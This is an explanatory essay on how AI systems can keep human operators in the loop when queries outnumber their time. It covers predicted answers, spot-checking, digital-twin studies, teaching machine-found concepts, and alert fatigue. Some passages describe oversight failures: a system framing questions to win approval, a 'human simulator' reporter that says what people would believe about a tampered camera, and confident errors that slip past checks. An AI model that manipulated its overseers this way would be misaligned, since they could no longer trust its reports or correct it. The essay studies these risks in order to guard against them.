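If an operator has time to answer only 50 of the 500 questions worth asking each day, the system has to settle the other 450 without her. It could use predicted answers, which are its estimates of what she would say. Coding tools that approve some actions automatically already work a little like this.

A predicted answer gives the system no new information about the operator, because the system derives it from what it already believes about her. But it can change what the system does. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay by Christiano, considers a program that buys any asset whose price it expects to rise. A court might have frozen the asset, or the purchase might be unethical. If the program predicts that its overseer would object, it can skip the purchase even though nobody wrote a rule about frozen assets.

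### One question in 100,000

Christiano doubted that people could stay involved in every medium- or long-term decision. In the same Arbital discussion, he argued that the effort could grow exponentially when people need AI help to answer questions. If the systems that help an operator with one question raise three more, and each of those needs the same help, the total reaches 364 questions after five rounds and 88,573 after ten.

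Under his alternative, each time the system needs feedback, it consults a person with a tiny probability, such as 0.001%. Whether or not it consults her, it predicts what she would say and acts on that prediction. Her real answer can arrive long after the decision, because its main use is to improve later predictions.

At this rate, a million decisions produce about ten questions. The operator could spend a working day on each and finish in two weeks. The system would then learn to predict her careful judgement, which may be better than the hurried answers she would give to thousands of real queries. Christiano didn't think the rate could fall to zero, because the predictor needs examples, and an overseer who is never consulted may forget what she is supposed to do.

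### Christiano's two claims

Suppose somebody has designed a genie that is safe as long as it consults people. Christiano's "pseudo-genie" follows the same design, except that predicted answers replace nearly all of the consultations. He made two claims about it:

- The weak claim is that if the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically, either it made an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would have failed catastrophically too.
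- The strong claim is that if the person behaves sensibly and the pseudo-genie still fails catastrophically, either it made a prediction that "seems obviously and badly wrong" or the real genie would have failed catastrophically too.

The strong claim would be more useful to operators, since obvious mistakes should be easier to prevent than subtle ones. Christiano set aside one exotic exception, in which the system makes absurd predictions because it believes it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the person.

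Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong". One problem is that a person who sees only the hundredth question may answer it differently from someone who has seen all hundred. For example, an operator who had personally approved 99 deletions might notice that the archive was nearly empty.

Yudkowsky's main objection to the strong claim was that a prediction can be obviously wrong to a person and still be reasonable given the AI's evidence. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red" again, and the person shouts that red is nothing like white. The barrels stand for questions, often philosophical ones, that the person's earlier answers don't settle. Yudkowsky thought people should stay involved for these cases.

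Small errors can also add up. Suppose a person would make a particular important remark about once in a hundred rounds of instructions. Guessing that she won't make it in any given round is right 99% of the time. But a system that guesses this way in every round leaves the remark out of all hundred, which could be catastrophic. If the system instead included the remark with 1% probability in each round, there would still be a 37% chance that it never appeared in the hundred rounds.

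Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that the remark becomes very likely by the hundredth round, so omitting it then would be a clear error. He thought a system with patchy knowledge of people might still make this error. There might also be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million rounds.

Earlier in the discussion, Christiano had suggested a classifier that flags any instruction a person would have a 1% chance of vigorously objecting to. If the missing remark is an objection, the classifier would catch it. But it might flag all hundred rounds, and the system would have to ask a hundred questions to get one objection.

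Yudkowsky also doubted that the genies people would want to build could reliably predict those people at the most critical moments. He thought a cautious genie could make a burrito with few side effects, and report any large ones, without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. He agreed that if a genie could reliably predict all of its orders, turning it into a pseudo-genie would be much easier than building it had been.

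### Would a fatal mistake look comical?

Christiano expected prediction errors too, but he thought most would be harmless as long as people behaved responsibly. A system needs only a vague understanding of people to predict that they won't order their own deaths.

In a comment under another of his posts on Arbital, he responded to the related objection that a predictor might learn a slightly wrong theory of what people want and follow it to a fatal conclusion. He wrote that such a prediction would look "comically bad" to a person, and that what matters is how hard it is for the system to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He asked how much of that impression comes from our being humans predicting other humans. Ryan Carey replied that the argument seems right for the sort of actions people normally take, but that a system searching for the highest-scoring action could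 still find a strange one that ends in catastrophe.

None of Christiano's replies deals directly with the barrels. He is probably right about the extreme cases, since any current language model can predict that people would object to being killed. The barrels are more of a problem for less extreme cases. Suppose an operator has said nine times that she doesn't care about creation dates, but her auditors will inspect the tenth folder. The prediction "She won't mind" would be wrong, but it wouldn't look comically wrong to a system that doesn't know about the audit.

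### Checking one answer in a hundred

Operators could find bad predictions by comparing some of them with real answers. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions using predicted answers, five of the predictions are seriously wrong, and the operator checks a random 1% of the decisions. The chance that her 100 checks include at least one of the five is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5%

She would need about 1,300 checks for a 50% chance of finding one, and about 4,500 for a 95% chance. At thirty seconds each, 4,500 checks would take more than 37 hours.

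In the long run, random checks at this rate catch one serious mistake in a hundred. At Christiano's rate of 0.001%, they would catch one in 100,000. That may be enough checks to train a good predictor, but far too few for operators to find out whether the predictor makes rare, serious mistakes.

The operator could do much better by checking the predictions the system is least certain about. The table gives her chance of finding at least one of the five mistakes in two extreme cases.

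| How she uses her 100 checks | All five mistakes are among the 100 least certain predictions | None of them is |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 5% | 5% |
| All on the least certain | 100% | 0% |
| 80 on the least certain, 20 at random | Almost 100% | 1% |

If the system reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, she finds all five mistakes with the same effort. If it is confident in its wrong answers, she finds none, and random checks would have been better. Both can happen with the barrels. After nine red barrels, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession gives a 91% chance that the next one is red, which might be low enough to prompt a check. After 99 red barrels, it gives 99%. A long run of ordinary cases therefore makes the system more certain that the next case is ordinary, even when it is an exception.

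In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with 88 paid online survey takers. Each person answered 25 demographic questions and three short surveys on topics such as crime and health care. OpenAI's GPT-4o then predicted their answers to 43 more questions, each on a seven-point scale. The system filled in an answer if the model gave it a probability above 75%, and otherwise left the question to the person.

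The system filled in 51% of the answers, so people had to answer only about half the questions. The predictions it was confident enough to use were off by 0.97 points on average, compared with 1.47 for those it didn't use.

However, the model was overconfident. It assigned an average probability of 89% to the predictions it used. If 89% of them had been exactly right, the average error would have been at most 0.67 points, even if all the rest had been off by the maximum of six. Chan and colleagues also don't compare the model with a simple guess, such as each question's most common answer, so it's unclear how much it had learned about each person.

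### Predicting a particular person

The best-known attempt to simulate individuals began in 2024, when an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. The original result was widely quoted as 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is relative to how well participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later, since people don't always answer the same way twice, and is not a raw rate of agreement. Simulations that used only demographic information reached about 70% on the same measure.

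Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) have since revised the study using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They removed questions that overlapped with the interview and did not give the model the answers it had to predict. The last column of the table shows each result divided by the participants' own consistency.

| Source of the answers | Match with the person's first answers | Relative to their own consistency |
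|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A system that ignores the person and always gives the most common answer scores 75%, so a score of 92% is less impressive than it sounds. With the interview and the survey, the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between that simple guess and the person's own consistency.

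The newer model doesn't seem to have made much difference. With interviews alone, the relative score was 85% in 2024 and is 87% now, though the two versions may not have scored exactly the same questions. Adding survey answers helped more, which suggests that greater capability won't improve predictions much unless the system also gets more information about the person. It may not need much more, since the model still matched 67.1% of answers after Park, Zou and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview.

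The results were worse when money was involved. Participants played five economic games with real payments, such as deciding how much to share with somebody else. Having a two-hour interview about each participant's life and their survey answers did not help the model predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.29 on average with both sources and by 0.27 with only demographics. Guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. When participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21.

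Other studies use a dataset called Twin-2K-500 to build "digital twins", which are simulations of individuals. According to *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), 2,058 people answered 500 questions, and researchers hold back 88 of those questions, from 17 tasks, to test predictions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that such twins are about 72% accurate, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Both figures are close to those of Park, Zou and colleagues.

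A system can score well on average and still fail to predict individuals, as did the one that assumed every user had the majority's tastes. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern when models predicted personality questionnaire results from people's writing. Many predictions stayed close to what the model would expect of people in general, so low average error wasn't evidence that it had learned about the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

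More information about the person can reduce this problem. Park, Zou and colleagues compared their simulations with a generic one that was given no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics matched the generic one 75% of the time and the real person only 61% of the time. Simulations based on the interview and survey matched the generic one 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time.

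### Questions of a new kind

These studies all test the model on questions it hasn't seen the person answer, but many are still on familiar subjects. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, the practice and test questions came from the same six surveys. Of the survey questions that Park, Zou and colleagues scored, people had directly answered about one in ten in their interviews and had given some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Park, Zou and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth conducting to predict answers about exercise.

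*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions on people and products that its system had not encountered before. The evidence supports transfer to new people and products within one pricing task, but doesn't show that the method works on other topics or other types of question. The economic games, where the interview and survey didn't help, are a reason to doubt that accuracy on one type of question carries over to another.

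An operator's instructions might be easier to predict than her opinions. She probably has a settled policy on backups, while many people answer survey questions they have never thought much about. But survey scores count every mistake equally, and a wrong guess about a backup can matter far more than one about her trust in the press.

Predicted answers therefore look most useful for queries that resemble ones the operator has already answered. If 90% of the 500 daily queries are like this, and the system predicts those answers well, she has time to answer the remaining 50. A more capable system that takes on new kinds of work might generate 1,000 queries a day, 20% of them unfamiliar. She would then have 200 to answer, four times as many, even though the predictor would be handling 800 instead of 450.

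## How can a system ask about a distinction its operators have no concept for?

Predicted answers are least reliable for queries unlike any the operator has answered before. The extreme case is a query about a machine-discovered distinction, which is a difference that a system represents and can act on but that its operators have no word or concept for. An operator who needs her files' creation dates can say so when asked. But if the query is about a distinction she has no concept for, the system must first explain it to her, and she will answer badly if the explanation is poor.

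### Carbon with extra neutrons

Soares describes programmers who want a system to produce diamond. They think of matter as atoms, so they label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model of the world. Then the system develops a better theory of physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool may now find no carbon atoms, which would leave the system indifferent between all the outcomes its new theory allows. Its behaviour would then depend on the tiny probability it still assigns to the old physics being right and fundamental carbon atoms existing somewhere.

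This is the ontology identification problem, which Soares traced to a 2011 paper by de Blanc. An ontology is the set of basic things in a model of the world, and the problem is to work out what the old labels refer to when that set changes. Ideally, the system would deduce that a nucleus with six protons is what the programmers called a carbon atom. Soares suggested that the system could reinterpret its training data whenever it finds a better model, but he thought that formalising this would require new ideas.

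Even if the system gets this right, the programmers' labels still fit both "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons." Every carbon nucleus has six protons, and most have six neutrons, but about one in a hundred has seven and a very few have eight. People who know only about atoms can't say which description they meant, because they didn't mean either. But they would probably care about the difference if they understood it. A diamond made entirely of carbon-14, the kind with eight neutrons, might look like any other, but it would be radioactive, and about half of it would turn into nitrogen over 5,700 years.

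### What the algorithm saw in a mug shot

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained an algorithm to predict which defendants judges would jail before trial, and tested it on cases from a county in North Carolina. Using only the defendant's mug shot, it explained between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. Detention rates differed by about 20 percentage points between the quarter of defendants the algorithm rated most likely to be jailed and the quarter it rated least likely. By comparison, the rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by less than 5 points.

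The algorithm predicted judges' decisions, not defendants' behaviour, and most of what it used was unfamiliar. Age, sex, race, skin colour and traits from earlier psychology research, such as how trustworthy a face looks, together explained only about 22% of the variation in its predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan also paid people to guess whom the judge would jail. The guesses were modestly accurate, but the algorithm was much more accurate and remained highly predictive after they controlled for the guesses.

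Suppose a system that prepares case summaries for a court found this pattern and asked the staff whether to ignore it. The staff would have to ask what the pattern was, and the system would have no word for it.

### Pairs that differ in one way

People often explain an image classifier by highlighting the pixels it relies on. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this on an algorithm that predicts age. Nearly every part of a face changes with age, so the method highlighted almost everything. It also didn't show how those parts would have to change to make the face look older.

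They had more success with pairs of faces. They used a second program, which had learned to generate realistic mug shots, to alter a synthetic face until the algorithm's prediction changed a lot, keeping the rest of the face as similar as possible. In one pair, the algorithm gave one version a 13% chance of detention and the other 41%.

They first checked this method on age, without telling people what the hidden feature was. People picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. Next, 54 people each looked at 50 pairs that differed in predicted detention. They learned the right answer after each guess and earned five cents for each correct guess. At first they did little better than chance, but their accuracy reached 67% after 30 pairs. People who looked at pairs of real mug shots, which differ in many irrelevant ways, were right only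 51.4% of the time even after practice.

Nearly 40% of the 54 people named how well-groomed the defendant looked. Ludwig and Mullainathan then made new pairs that differed as little as possible in grooming. This time about 22% of the comments, from 52 people, described how heavy or full the face was. Both ideas were new even to people who worked in a public defender's office and a legal aid society.

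This is good evidence that people can sometimes describe a pattern that only a machine had detected, but their descriptions cover little of it. Grooming explains about 2.5% of the variation in the algorithm's predictions, and a heavy face about 3.8%. Adding both to the previously known factors raises the explained share from 22% to 27%. If later rounds added as much as the first two did, explaining the rest would take about 30 more rounds with some 50 people in each. An operator who says "grooming shouldn't count" has therefore settled a small part of the distinction, though she might believe she has settled all of it and the system might treat it that way.

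An accuracy of 67% is also a weak basis for a query. If an operator's yes/no answers are wrong at random a third of the time, each answer removes at most about 0.09 bits of uncertainty, so the system would need around twelve to learn as much as it could from one reliable answer.

"Well-groomed" is an ordinary English phrase, so the method seems to have led people to a part of the pattern they already had words for, and they may have missed the parts they couldn't name. The pictures must also show the difference. A face generator can vary only the features it has learned to draw, and a carbon-14 diamond might look like any other in an ordinary photograph.

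### Lessons from a chess program

Some distinctions show up only in a long series of decisions, so a system has to teach them with worked examples. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for patterns that lead to particular plans, and kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. Then they found chess positions to illustrate each one.

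Four grandmasters took part, including three with ratings above 2700, which puts them among the best players in the world. They first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Converted from percentages, the results were:

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after it |
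|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, since some of the moves went against principles that strong players learn early. In one puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn in front of its own king, and the grandmaster called the plan "not natural". However, all four players saw AlphaZero's calculations, so there was no control group. Schut and colleagues also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before.

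The conditions were also unusually good. Schut and colleagues chose champions partly because people learn best from material only slightly beyond what they already know. An ordinary operator may be much further behind her system than a grandmaster is behind AlphaZero. Even the grandmasters needed four demanding puzzles for each concept, along with AlphaZero's analysis of them, which is far more work than answering a typical query.

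### New words

Once an operator has learned a distinction, a name for it would let her use it again without another lesson. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and AI systems need new words for this purpose. An operator who has learned the word "carbon-14" can put "no carbon-14 in jewellery" in her instructions, so one lesson could replace many later queries.

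They also think new words would prevent misunderstandings. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". This name suggests that the network's concept matches the human one, but it probably differs in systematic ways, and a new word would remind people to find out how.

One objection is that larger models trained on more human data will come to share people's concepts, so the gap will close without new words. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were approaching human performance, but that superhuman machines will widen it. This matters for query rates because, if the gap widens, operators will need to learn new concepts before they can answer questions about a growing share of a system's ambiguities.

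The face and chess studies suggest that many machine-discovered distinctions may be new combinations of things people already understand. People could describe part of the mug-shot pattern in plain English, and Schut and colleagues found strong links between AlphaZero's concepts and familiar ones such as gaining space. But both studies looked for concepts that people could learn, so they provide little evidence about how many concepts people couldn't learn.

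Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* gives examples from one person's work with coding assistants. The assistants coined phrases such as "deception-affordance example" and "3-submission backtest budget" without explaining them, so each phrase led to another question, with the operator asking the system what it meant.

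A model can also try to define a new word itself. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. Each word stood for a kind of answer, such as a single-sentence reply, and they taught it with 2,100 examples of a request for that kind of answer followed by a suitable reply. Training changed only the model's representation of the new word. They then asked Gemma what the word meant, replaced the word in the request with its explanation, and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this "plug-in evaluation".

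Across seven concepts, the new words produced 92% of the intended change on average, Gemma's longer explanations produced 83%, and the first one-word synonym it suggested produced only 25%. The explanations fell far short for one concept, answers that use "like" unusually often. The new word for this concept worked fully, but Gemma's explanation of it produced only 32% of the change, so Gemma could act on the distinction much better than it could describe it.

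Gemma also suggested a stranger synonym, "lack", for the word that meant "single-sentence". When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a "machine-only synonym" because the two models treat it as a request for brevity and people don't.

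An explanation can therefore work well on a machine and still mean nothing to an operator. Testing explanations on weaker models instead of people may not catch this. A commenter on *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* similarly argued that weak models misunderstand things differently from people who lack context.

### Asking about the results

The system could ask about the distinction's consequences without mentioning the concept. Programmers who know only about atoms wouldn't understand "Should nuclei with eight neutrons count as carbon?", but they could answer "Would you mind if the diamond were radioactive?" in seconds. This is probably the best approach for many distinctions, since the operators need only know whether they like the result.

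However, the system has to choose which consequences to mention. If it asks operators only whether they mind the diamond turning into nitrogen over thousands of years, they may well say no, and the system will make them a radioactive ring. It needs a good filter to choose the consequence they would care about, just as it needed one to choose which ambiguity to ask about.

Operators who never learn the concept also can't add relevant knowledge of their own. Suppose they say that a little radiation is fine because the diamond will sit in a sealed case. The case is next door to a laboratory that dates old bones by measuring their carbon-14, and dust from the workshop could ruin its results. An operator who had heard only about radiation in a sealed case probably wouldn't think of the laboratory, though one who had learned about carbon-14 might.

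### Checking what the operator learned

An operator can learn a concept from a lesson that is only close to the intended one. The words people used most often to describe the mug-shot pairs included "shaved", "moustache" and "scruffy". Someone who thought the algorithm was reacting to facial hair could have guessed many of the pairs correctly.

The system can use new examples to test whether an operator has learned the distinction, but random examples may not reveal a misunderstanding. Suppose "has facial hair" and "is badly groomed" give the same answer for 95% of faces. With 20 random faces, there is a 36% chance that the two ideas agree on all of them, so an operator who had learned the wrong one could get a perfect score. The system could instead pick five faces on which the ideas disagree, such as men with neat beards and clean-shaven men with filthy hair. An operator who had learned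 the wrong idea would then get all five wrong, and somebody guessing at random would have only a 3% chance of getting them all right.

It helps to ask the operator for her reasoning as well as her choice, because both right and wrong choices can mislead. In one puzzle, one of the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move before any lesson but missed a quiet queen move that was part of the plan. The player then failed a later puzzle based on the same concept, and Schut and colleagues concluded that the player hadn't learned it. In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but played something else.

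Well-chosen examples can rule out only the misunderstandings that the system has thought of. To find others, it could ask the operator to describe the distinction in her own words, then test whether people who haven't seen the examples can use her description. Ludwig and Mullainathan did something similar. They asked 343 other people to rate mug shots for grooming, collected about 192,000 ratings, and found that the ratings correlated with the algorithm's predictions. This confirmed that the first group hadn't imagined the feature. It also showed that the feature explained little of the algorithm's pattern, which the first group's descriptions alone couldn't have revealed.

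### An answer about a concept that is minutes old

An operator may understand a distinction and still not know what she wants. Research on consumer choice, including Fischhoff (1991) and Bettman et al. (1998), suggests that people often construct their preferences as they go along rather than recalling ones they already have. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) draws on this research to argue that AI agents should help users form preferences as well as ask about them.

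One paper divides product features into three kinds. People can state a preference about some features, such as price, when asked. For others they first need to see examples, and for a third kind, such as the choice between viscose and lyocell fabric, they need an explanation. In a study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater, and all of them asked for examples or an explanation at least once across ten features. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

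People therefore usually give an answer after a short lesson. But Saracay and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't blank, so these figures don't show whether people would give the same answer a week later or would like the sweater. Shoppers also have an easier job than Soares's programmers, since they already know what it is like to wear a sweater.

Saracay and colleagues had AI models help simulated shoppers who couldn't state some preferences until the model showed them the right examples or explained the relevant feature. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led shoppers to the right item 57% of the time when questions alone could reveal every preference, but only 28% when they couldn't. In a typical conversation, none of the five models offered any technical explanation. GPT-5.2 used one in five of its questions to confirm something the shopper had already made clear. Newer models may do better, but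 the test shows that a system can ask many questions and still leave its user unable to answer the important ones.

This simulation leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that people's preferences may change as they become aware of them. Each simulated shopper's preferences are fixed in advance, based on an item that a real person bought or rated highly, so an agent can uncover them but can't alter them. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be less stable.

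Unstable answers are worth surprisingly little. Suppose a plan that uses carbon-14 is worth 10 if the operator would still accept it after a year's experience and −30 if she would come to object, and the system thinks the two are equally likely. A plan that uses ordinary carbon is worth 0. The table shows the value of asking her now, assuming her first answer is equally likely to match her later view whether she would accept or object.

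| How often her first answer matches her later view | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 75% or less (but at least 50%) | 0 |

At 75%, the system should use ordinary carbon whatever she says. If it expects a hasty answer, it should either stick with the safe plan or give her a much better lesson. It could also run a small, reversible trial first, so that she has some experience to draw on when she answers.

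The table assumes that she will have a settled view after a year. If she is constructing her preference, her view next year may depend on what she said today and on what the system did as a result. Operators could reasonably treat the later view as the better guide, because it is based on more experience. But if the system helped shape both answers, the later one isn't an independent check on the first.

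### Who frames the question

A system that introduces a concept also chooses the word for it, the examples and which consequences to mention. The operator can fill in whatever the system leaves out when it asks about something familiar, but nearly everything she knows about a concept she learned minutes ago came from the system.

A system could ask "May I make a diamond that could serve as a tiny battery for thousands of years?" or "May I make a radioactive diamond?" about the same stone. Both descriptions would be true, but an operator might well say yes to the first question and no to the second.

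Suppose there are eight important facts about a distinction, four that favour the system's plan and four that count against it, and the operator has time to hear three. Only four of the 56 possible sets of three contain nothing but favourable facts, so a system that chose at random would give her a one-sided account in the plan's favour 7% of the time. A system that had learned which presentations win approval might do so every time, without intending to deceive her.

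Ludwig and Mullainathan had a related worry that they might read their own ideas into the altered faces if they named the features themselves. They had outsiders name the features instead, and research assistants who didn't know the study's findings sorted the answers. An organisation could similarly have people study the system's examples without its commentary and then write the question for the operators.

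The system could also put the same question to two operators, framed in opposite ways. If they agree, the framing probably didn't decide the answer, although two people can agree by chance. If they disagree, the system should be wary of treating either answer as the organisation's preference. With only two people, the disagreement might come from their different values instead of the framing, so for important questions it would be better to put each version to several people. This multiplies the number of queries, so operators could justify it only for a few questions.

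Fuller descriptions give the system less choice about what to leave out. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the models' descriptions of items with ones that covered every feature in the catalogue, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. But their catalogues had only 77 to 102 features each. Nobody has a catalogue of everything that might matter about a distinction discovered by a machine, and if the system writes one, it again decides what to leave out.

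### Differences nobody can check

An operator can eventually discover that a diamond is radioactive by testing it, but some differences would leave no sign she could recognise. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI uses to protect a diamond from thieves.

The AI considers many sequences of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each. People can't follow the actions, but they can judge from the predicted video whether the result is good. In effect, the AI asks them about consequences instead of concepts. However, some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still showed it on its pedestal. That video might look exactly the same as one of a safe diamond, so showing people both wouldn't help them see the difference.

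To predict the false video correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting it to report such facts honestly. People already know what a stolen diamond is, so the AI doesn't need to teach them a new concept, but they can't check its answer.

An obvious approach is to train a "reporter", an added part of the AI that answers questions in plain language. People can train it on simple cases where they know what happened and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would pass this training:

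- A "direct translator" converts what the AI knows into human terms. If the AI keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault.
- A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

In the simple cases, the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers. After undetectable tampering, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training cases, training would favour the simulator, because a perfect simulator reproduces their mistakes and scores 100%, while a perfect translator scores 99%.

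Christiano and colleagues consider ontology identification a crucial part of this problem. A direct translator has to find human concepts such as "diamond" in a model that may contain nothing like them, just as Soares's system has to find carbon atoms among protons and neutrons.

The tests described earlier wouldn't expose a human simulator, because they use examples whose answers people can verify. A filter built on a human simulator would miss the theft, just as it would miss the abandoned friend in Soares's earlier example. A suspicious operator who asked whether the diamond was still there would get a confident "yes".

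## How does a heavy load of questions change the answers?

A system can ask about the right things, in words its operator understands, and still learn nothing if she has stopped thinking about her answers. Query fatigue is the decline in the care or accuracy of answers as queries accumulate. Despite the name, much of the evidence points to causes other than tiredness, some of which would affect even a rested operator.

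### When most alarms are false

Some of the best data come from hospitals, where machines interrupt staff all day. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors raised about 2.6 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is about one every eight minutes at each bed.

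Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak on most of the monitor's channels, set off 45% of these alarms, so the figure for a typical patient could be quite different. True alarms often needed no action either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device was already correcting the problem, the monitors gave 168 true warnings of ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, and under treatment guidelines, shorter episodes don't need drugs.

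Even well-rested nurses may ignore monitors like these, because they have learned, correctly, that an alarm probably doesn't indicate a real problem. Occasionally a patient is seriously harmed as a result. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing.

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses handled 61% of alarms ineffectively, for example by silencing them without finding out the cause. After the nurses started using a manual on managing alarms, the figure was still 53%.

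Doctors treat computer warnings about drugs in much the same way. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. In the paper's own data, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Many overrides are justified, because the doctor knows something about the patient that isn't in the computer.

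A question about something an operator doesn't care about is a false alarm to her, so a rough filter is less attractive than it looked earlier. If the filter passes 100 features when only ten matter, 90% of the questions she sees are false alarms, about the same rate as with the heart monitors.

An operator may not complain about a heavy load of questions. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one hospital worker said the alerts caused no fatigue, because staff had stopped relying on them.

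### Too many reminders, or the same one again

Ancker and colleagues asked whether clinicians ignore alerts because they have too much to deal with or because each alert loses its effect over time. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. The clinicians' software gave drug warnings and about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening.

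Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the chance that a clinician would accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that a heavy workload alone makes people careless, although yearly totals are a poor measure of how clinicians feel at the end of a long shift.

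Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from the day they appeared to see whether reminders lose their effect over time. Acceptance started high and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

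It's also unclear how much of the drop in acceptance was carelessness, because nobody checked which overrides were correct. Clinicians who had overridden a drug warning once overrode repeats of it for the same patient 99.9% of the time. But a doctor who decides in March that a patient can safely take two drugs together usually has no reason to decide differently in June.

A system that remembers its operator's answers doesn't have to ask the same question twice, so the effect of repeats may be easier to avoid. Varied messages can overload people too. Ancker and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which Baseman and colleagues sent public health messages by email, fax or text. With each additional message per week, the odds that people remembered what a message said fell by 41%.

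### Warnings people stop seeing

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and kept falling after that. Fatigue is very unlikely to explain a drop after only two exposures.

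The effect also lasts beyond a single session. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern across a five-day working week. In a field experiment reported in *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that people heeded permission warnings much less after three weeks. Adherence fell far more slowly among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

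The security warnings may have worn off when the vaccine reminders didn't because a security warning looks the same each time and usually carries the same message, while each vaccine reminder concerns a different patient. The clinicians had also already seen thousands of alerts in the same format, so the reminders may not have seemed new to them even at first.

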